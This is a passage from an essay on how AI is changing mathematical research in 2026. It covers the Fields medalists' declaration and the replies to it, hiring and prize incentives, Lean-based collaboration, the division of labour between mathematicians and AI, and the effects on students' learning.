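Greene and McCoy would therefore get no credit for what may have been the part of their work that took the most effort. Guo wants to measure what people add now that tools are available, and effort is a poor measure of that, though the result seems harsh. His rule would also treat Bessis's two papers very differently than the profession did. If AI could have supplied the proofs but not the definitions, most of the credit would go to the paper that Bessis never submitted.

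Guo points out that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's style, so his rule applies the same standard to every paper. Authors therefore gain nothing by concealing AI use, as they might if they were asked what they did themselves. He still wants them to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, and would give a little extra credit for a clear account of approaches that failed.

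Finding out what a tool could reproduce is much harder. First Proof could test this because its solutions had never appeared online. Once a paper is public, a model may find it or have learned it in training. The answer also depends on the date and the budget. If Greene and McCoy had finished their work a few years earlier, no tool could have reproduced the proof, so evaluators would have to fix a date for the comparison. GPT-6 Astra resolved one Erdős problem in all six attempts but others only after failures, so evaluators would also have to decide how often a tool must succeed before a result counts as reproducible. Guo's rule is therefore more useful as a question for a committee to discuss than as a formula.

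### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories include Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska, and Yu Deng, one of the 2026 winners. The medalists drafted it within about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had. Almost 5,000 people had signed by September 13, and more than 7,200 by September 16.

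The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark, for the following reasons:

1. Famous problems are landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught.
2. The primary goal is conceptual understanding, and a solved problem is only a proxy for it.
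3. Companies often announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work.
4. An idea that AI produces becomes part of mathematics only if people are willing to develop it and pass it on. Producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas instead.

They expect other scientific and creative professions to face the same problem. They also write that AI could accelerate real understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

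In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. OpenAI has given him early and free access to models, but he has never taken money from the company.

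The mathematician Benjamin Collas holds nearly the opposite view. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. On his view, people who fear machines taking over theorem proving are worried about the wrong loss. Both Gowers and Collas could be right about their own motivations, but Gowers has more to lose from AI that solves problems on demand.

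*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections will not age well. He compares famous theorems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by satellite navigation, with nobody missing the old methods. But satellite navigation gives sailors the position they wanted, while the medalists complain that a bare solution does not give them what they wanted. Nguyen's stronger point is that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested, as Andrew Sutherland did when he used the Riemann hypothesis to settle Robin's inequality.

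The other reply, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, is more damaging because he agrees with the medalists about understanding. He finds it naive to complain that companies have commercial goals. He argues that mathematicians themselves built a system that rewards the number of papers, and they tell young researchers to publish or perish, so they can hardly blame machines for becoming very good at producing papers. He thinks the 25 Fields medalists wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

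This criticism is fair when applied to the declaration, which makes no specific proposals, whereas the Leiden group made 23 recommendations. It is less fair to Tao, who had called in his August essay for less emphasis on being first.

The medalists' argument also depends on AI solving problems without producing useful new ideas. Goedecke thinks it is unclear whether that is true. OpenAI's unit distance proof is at least one counterexample, since it soon helped mathematicians solve other problems. But nine experts had streamlined the proof first, which fits the medalists' claim that AI's ideas need people to develop them.

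### Are the good problems running out?

Tao also worries that AI is using up good open problems. OpenAI's October release alone contained solutions or progress on 372 of them. New results raise new questions, so this number doesn't show that the total stock is shrinking. But supervisors need problems for their students that are open, interesting and solvable within a few years. The medalists write that they often choose students' problems mainly to develop skills. If an AI system solves such a problem first, the student can no longer publish the first solution.

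The student can still learn from it, as Gowers's own childhood shows. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He seems to have written down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

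Gowers tried other powers and noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). This didn't prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers did not know that, so he learned just as much. He also did not need a publication from it. A solved problem loses most of its value to a doctoral student because the profession gives so little credit for solving it again, so the reward system causes part of the shortage.

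Gans (2026), an economist, is less sympathetic to the medalists in *The Mathematicians are struggling*. He recalls that people who went to a library for one book often noticed a more interesting one beside it. Online search ended these chance discoveries, and he has not been to a library for decades. The comparison suggests that people get used to losing them. The medalists would reply that in mathematics, the discoveries made along the way were the main reason to look for a proof.

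András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, admits that he fears for his job but opposes protecting problems from AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public mathematical knowledge to grow, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both.

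Tao has suggested an "analysis-required" label for open problems, which falls between these positions. A bare answer would not be enough to settle a problem with this label. Anyone could still use AI on it, but they would also have to contribute some understanding. A company could still announce a bare answer, so the label would work only if journals and employers gave the credit to whoever supplied the analysis.

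### Hiring

Hiring committees have to judge candidates long before the profession can agree on new values. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They expect a culture that values understanding, judgment and communication to replace the "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on priority and a list of publications. Committees should therefore rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

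A group of faculty in theoretical computer science has proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, together with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* in November 2026. The cutoff lets older papers keep their value as evidence, because they date from a time when proofs were still hard to produce.

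The limit reduces the reward for writing many papers but does not remove it. Suppose each AI-assisted paper has a 10 percent chance of being excellent. A candidate who writes three papers has a 27 percent chance of having at least one excellent paper, while a candidate who writes twelve and submits the best three has a 72 percent chance. The number of papers a candidate can produce may also depend on money. Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts on the Erdős problems cost over $220,000 for five resolutions, which few applicants could afford. The Leiden group warns that rewarding AI use for its own sake would disadvantage people without access to these tools.

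Testing applicants' understanding can restore some of the evidence that a theorem used to provide. In the earlier example, only 14 percent of the 630 applicants with a theorem had exceptional insight. Suppose a committee questions all 630, and 90 percent of the exceptional candidates pass but only 20 percent of the others do. Then 81 exceptional candidates and 108 others pass, so 43 percent of those who pass are exceptional. That is still well below the 74 percent of applicants with a theorem who used to be exceptional.

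Questioning people also takes far more time than counting their papers. If three professors spent an hour with each of the 630, they would need 1,890 hours in total, so a committee could question only a short list of people, which it would still have to draw up from papers and letters. Talks and oral examinations may also favor confident speakers over people who think slowly and well. Committees could reduce this by giving candidates time to prepare, or by discussing a problem with them over several days.

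### Prizes and contests

Prizes reward being first even more openly than hiring does. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two more claimed solutions since then, both with the help of AI. The institute pays only after a solution is published and generally accepted, but it still rewards solving a stated problem. Goedecke notes that it is much easier to give a prize for that than for a better explanation.

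One student contest has changed the task it sets. In August 2026 students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open conjectures and build new theories. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Then Tasmin Chu, a graduate student there, wrote an open letter against the event, which was signed by about 2,000 mathematicians. They feared a flood of bad mathematics and expected AI companies to take credit for talented undergraduates' work.

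Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the two sides together, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. Both AI companies dropped out as sponsors, and a nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over. Under the new format, teams work for 40 hours, and some then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors.

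There are many old theorems with difficult proofs, and the same theorem can be reproved more than once. One candidate on the organizers' list has a proof of more than 250 pages that fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. But judging the entries is harder than in a race to solve open problems, because Lean can confirm that a new proof is correct, but people have to decide whether it is better than the old one.

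## Who does what: the division of work between people and machines

Judging whether a new proof is better than an old one, as the Caltech organizers do, is only one of the jobs in a research project. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Tao listed six at a public conversation in March 2026: proposing a problem, thinking of strategies, choosing one, carrying it out, verifying the result and communicating it. Mathematicians have long specialized in subjects such as number theory, but each used to do all six tasks and had to be reasonably good at them. Other sciences have technical staff and project managers for some of this work.

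### Why every mathematician did every task

A proof fails if any of its steps fails. In his Stanford talk, Tao contrasted this with other sciences, where one slightly wrong data point usually does little harm. Collaborators therefore checked each other's work line by line, which they could do only if each of them understood nearly all the mathematics. If every member checks what each of the others wrote, a team of five needs 20 checks and a team of 20 needs 380. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao put the usual maximum size of a collaboration at about five people.

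Timothy Gowers tried to get past this limit in 2009 with the Polymath Project, in which anyone could work on an open problem in the comments of a blog. According to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, the first project succeeded after a few months and thousands of comments, and 15 more followed over the next decade. The most famous began after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Volunteers lowered the bound to 246 in about a year. Tao blames the decline of the projects on the work of moderating the comments and checking every contribution by hand, which he describes as basically a full-time job.

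### How Lean let strangers work together

In November 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that if adding pairs of a set's members gives unusually few different sums, the set must have a strong underlying structure. For example, adding pairs of different numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 17 different sums, while ten numbers with no pattern can give 45.

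Four days later Tao invited volunteers to formalize the proof in Lean. Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, drew up a plan with 13 sections, and Tao broke these into lemmas of about five lines each. He posted a list of 22 unfinished lemmas, and people claimed them by replying. More than 20 people completed the project in about three weeks.

The contributors needed different skills. People who knew the argument decided how to divide it up, and Lean programmers turned the pieces into code. Others proved a single lemma without understanding the rest of the argument. Lean checked every contribution, so Tao did not have to know or trust the person who sent it. By the end, Tao was writing little code himself and spent his time finding tasks for others.

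Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, doubted that other projects could copy this, because Tao's fame had attracted the volunteers. He also pointed out that such work did little for a young mathematician's job prospects.

Tao's next project used the same approach to find new results. The participants took 4,694 laws of algebra, such as the commutative law, x + y = y + x, and asked of each law whether it implies each of the others, which makes about 22 million questions. An operation that obeys one law but not another shows that the first does not imply the second. For example, averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, because averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

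Simple computer scripts settled more than 99 percent of the questions within days. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that for many of the rest, contributors found structural ideas that helped older theorem-proving programs solve one or more pairs. By the end of March 2025, six months after the start, four questions remained. In spring 2026 Tao estimated that the best language models could answer 99.9 percent of the 22 million questions, but would need half an hour for each, or 11 million hours in total. He therefore recommends using the cheapest tools first and saving expensive models and human experts for what is left.

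Lean made it possible for people to specialize in writing formal proofs, but by summer 2026 AI systems were doing most of the work that the PFR volunteers had done.

### How much work to automate

At the March event, Tao said the amount of AI a project can usefully use before the output turns to slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Suppose a model proposes 100 strategies for a problem and an expert needs an hour to judge each one. A faster model that proposes 1,000 gives the expert another 900 hours of work. If the model instead writes complete proof attempts in Lean, a computer can reject the failures, and 1,000 attempts give the expert no more work than 100.

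Nobody has a scale for strictness, so "proportionate" isn't meant literally, but the rule fits what happened in 2026. Dozens of agents could work on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days because Lean checked their output, while far fewer prose submissions were enough to overwhelm the Erdős problems website. If the rule holds, the search for good definitions and theories will probably be the hardest work to automate, since only experts can judge the results, and they may need years to do so.

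However, a check can test one goal strictly without testing the others. Tao therefore distinguishes formalization meant only to establish that a theorem is true from formalization that should also produce readable, reusable code. He would give the first kind entirely to AI. For the second, he thought in spring 2026 that people should still organize the project and give AI only small, well-defined tasks. He worried that a messy formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would leave volunteers with little reason to write a good one. Axiom Math has since announced a machine-checked proof of the classification, so mathematicians will soon find out whether he was right.

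### Working arrangements in 2026

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who left college before finishing, began giving language models batches of Erdős problems in December 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem sound easier than it was. Price then gives each solution to a fresh instance of the model to check, and continues until he has something that looks workable. He does this by hand, whereas a harness does it automatically.

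By January 4, 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had found a proof for problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, to verify the proof's logic. Another user of the site, Nat Sothanaphan, had ChatGPT write it up. The only work people did was to choose the problem, search for earlier solutions and pass the results from one program to the next.

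Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, so Barreto helps him find experts who will. For problem 1196, the experts included Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who became their co-authors. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Tao says the model's proof of about ten pages was correct, but that it proved one key lemma without identifying it as Mertens's theorem, a standard result. An expert who recognizes the theorem can replace that passage with a citation.

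Wouter van Doorn does more of the mathematics himself. He works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago. He says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas came from a model. He studies an idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He thinks current AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, yet his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and would not hire a machine to play instead.

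Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. He still expects most good mathematicians to use AI. Price's method depends on experts who are willing to check his solutions, and he will have trouble finding them if, like Alon, they lose interest in a type of problem once AI can solve it.

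In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) give the most detailed account of who did what. They used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove five new results about Banach spaces, which are often infinite-dimensional versions of ordinary space in which every vector has a length. One result says that every infinite-dimensional space of a certain kind contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 in which any two are at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed positive ε. This holds even if one of the two is multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. Mathematicians already knew how to keep the distances above 1, but the excess could shrink toward zero along the sequence.

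One of the authors proposed the fifth problem, and two other mathematicians proposed the first four. Nobody gave the model lemmas or told it how to use its partial results. Its proofs of the first four were essentially correct, though it credited a theorem to the wrong source, made some small errors and called some steps "immediate" that needed checking. For the fifth, it got the overall structure and most of the details right, but only sketched some steps and used terms before defining them. The authors reorganized this proof and filled in what was missing, and the finished version is about 50 pages long.

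Acuaviva and Acuaviva say verification was one of their main bottlenecks. They found it much easier to get a plausible argument than to check that every step was correct and every cited theorem applied. The model gave two proofs of the result about separated vectors, but they print only one because they have not yet checked the other thoroughly enough. They chose Banach spaces because they knew the field well enough to check the results. This is only one project, and it has no Lean proofs, but it illustrates Tao's rule, since the amount of AI output they could publish depended on how much they could read.

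| Work | Who chose the problem | What found the proof | Who or what checked it | Who wrote the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Price and Barreto | GPT-5.2 Pro | Aristotle | ChatGPT |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Price and Barreto | A GPT model | Expert co-authors | The co-authors |
| Van Doorn's recent papers | Van Doorn | Mostly language models | Van Doorn | Van Doorn |
| Five Banach space results | Mathematicians | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The authors | The authors, from the model's drafts |

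Some leading mathematicians also check AI output themselves. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes how two Fields medalists use AI. Martin Hairer looks for errors in AI output, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words. Jacob Tsimerman uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the results independently. The survey's examples were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how common these habits are.

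### Which tasks will people keep?

One forecast is that people will move from proving theorems to choosing problems and explaining results. In the Scientific American interview, soon after the PFR project, Tao predicted new specialties. Some mathematicians would manage large projects without understanding all the mathematics, some would train AI on particular subjects, and others would rewrite AI proofs so people can read them. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao imagined junior researchers using AI to prove results under a senior colleague's direction, and others studying the latest literature to propose new questions.

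The main reason for this forecast is that machines do best on work that can be strictly checked. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds a historical reason. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, but mathematicians have mostly forgotten his proof, while Évariste Galois's way of thinking about such equations transformed algebra. The essay concludes that machines can do more of the technical work while people look for the ideas that give it direction. The example shows that ideas can matter more than proofs, but it doesn't show that only people can have those ideas.

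Forecasts that reserve for people the work machines cannot yet do tend to become outdated quickly. In the same interview, Tao expected that it would take many years before a group of people and AI systems could prove a big theorem by joining small pieces. Less than three years after the PFR project, AI agents working together produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

A second forecast is that machines will also take over choosing and explaining. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to keep formulating and ranking questions for now, but concede that AI may become better at this too. Collas wrote in August that no system yet decided which definitions were worth making, but that he knew of nothing that would prevent one from doing so.

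Machines already choose some problems. Before working on their five selected results, Acuaviva and Acuaviva built a system that searches published papers for open questions, selects some and tries to solve them. It can choose only from questions people have already written down, and according to their paper, these are often not the central ones in the field. Still, mathematicians do much the same work when they look for a manageable question in the literature.

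Even those who expect machines to do everything better don't conclude that people will stop doing mathematics. Litt thinks human understanding can deepen even as producing new mathematics depends on it less and less. But he finds it plausible that understanding will stall if universities and journals don't adapt. Etingof and Gerovitch expect society to need people who interpret mathematics for others. They also give practical reasons why jobs may survive: students still attend university although excellent lectures are available online, and some donors have given money that can be spent only on academic mathematics.

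### Can a machine decide what matters?

Braverman goes further in his December 2026 essay, arguing that deciding which theorems matter will remain a human task however good machines become. He reasons that all theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use, so they matter only because people value them. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". In his view, machines cannot overtake people at this task because people set the standard, not because people have better taste.

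He also defends mathematicians against the charge of moving the goalposts. If someone learned to make gold at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price that evening. Mathematicians may likewise value proofs less once they become easy to produce. But buyers and sellers set the price of gold, and appraisers follow it, so the example shows that scarcity affects value without showing that a profession can choose what to value.

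His main claim is true in a narrow sense. If a model ranked a conjecture as the most important in number theory but no mathematician cared about it, it would not matter to mathematicians. But people can keep the right to decide while leaving most of the decisions to machines. Suppose a model looks through 10,000 questions and shows a mathematician the best ten. She makes the final choice, but the model has already excluded 9,990. If she always takes its first suggestion, the model is in effect making the final choice too. Braverman sees a similar danger for society, because he thinks people cannot govern it if everyone defers blindly to machines.

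Collas gives a reason why people might have to do more than approve a machine's suggestions. A program trained to rank definitions learns from what people valued in the past, but a good definition is one that mathematicians can build on later, which nobody knows when the program ranks it. Human experts find out by using the definition, and a machine that did mathematics could do the same. The argument is a good reason not to trust today's rankings, but it doesn't show that only people can judge definitions.

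It is also unclear who "us" refers to. When Tao announced his project on algebraic laws, the mathematician John Baez called it "a colossal waste of time". The project later produced magma cohomology, a structure that Baez, an expert on the subject, had never seen. Mathematicians can disagree about what matters and change their minds, and a machine's ranking would not settle such a dispute.

Mathematicians can also lose influence to other people. AI companies decide which problems to give their strongest models, and Tao and the other Fields medalists object to how the companies have used that power. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, places more of the blame on mathematicians. The open letter against the Caltech contest warned that people might be "forced" to abandon projects when AI proves the same results. Sussman argues, much as Doğan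 does, that the profession's own reward system would be what forces them. If so, that system was already shaping many of these decisions before AI arrived.

Braverman is right that machines cannot take away people's authority to decide what they value. But that authority doesn't guarantee that people will use it well, or that the work will employ many of them. He adds that a community is a credible judge only if plenty of its members actively do mathematics. He answers the worry that supporting them wastes money by noting that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, though someone has to train their successors.

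### What students lose when AI solves their problems

In the otherwise optimistic essay *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) says that students and early-career researchers have the most reason to worry. They used to learn by doing tasks that AI can now do for them. At the OpenAI event, Tao said that researchers could give AI tedious work they might once have given to graduate students. In his Stanford talk, he said that one purpose of a research project is to make the people doing it better at solving problems. He compares doing the work oneself to hiking to a waterfall, and using AI to arriving by helicopter. The helicopter passenger gets the photograph but misses the chance to notice wildlife, meet other people and glimpse a better place to go next.

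Tao has noticed that homework scores have risen and in-person exam scores have fallen, though they haven't collapsed. His impression is that the weakest students use AI to reach an average level, while the best tend to avoid it for fear of losing their skills. He says he has no hard data, so this is weak evidence of how much skill students are losing.

The loss would matter even if AI solved every routine problem correctly. Van Doorn can simplify a model's proof because he learned mathematics before models could do it for him, and the Banach space authors could find gaps because they knew the field. Students who never fill in missing steps will find it hard to notice them. If universities train fewer people who can check and explain proofs, the later stages will become even slower.

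Dividing up the work makes it harder to understand a whole proof. A volunteer on the PFR project could prove a single lemma without understanding the rest, which helped the project but taught the volunteer only a small part of the argument. Klowden and Tao therefore want mathematicians to stay broadly familiar with every stage of the work, even if they specialize in a few. That would mean giving students a broader education than their eventual jobs require.

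In his August essay, Tao recommends restricting AI quite tightly in education, since producing correct homework does not make anyone a mathematician. Students can still learn from solved problems, as Gowers did as a boy, but they have to do the work themselves. An in-person exam without AI can test whether they have. For other assessments, Tao suggests projects, presentations and conversations. He also wants students to learn to verify AI output independently.

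He also describes a Harvard class that worked together on a prompt to help an AI system score as high as possible on the final exam. Some students wrote test problems, others wrote prompts or evaluated the answers, and another group coordinated the work. With their prompt, the system scored about 50 percent on the exam from two years earlier. The students who evaluated answers had to know what a correct solution looked like. But those who only coordinated may have learned less mathematics, so a teacher would need to rotate the jobs.

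Etingof and Gerovitch want graduate programs, like hiring committees, to rely more on oral examinations and other direct contact, and less on papers. They also propose research labs in which people think through problems together and carefully use and check AI output, and they would respect mathematicians who prefer not to use AI. A lab like this could show students how research goes wrong as well as how it succeeds. Polymath did this publicly, so graduate students could read about the dead ends. Commercial models, Tao complains, reveal little about how they reach their answers. The model's original outputs for the Banach space paper are online, however, so a supervisor could ask students to find the gaps in its fifth proof and compare their repairs with the published version.
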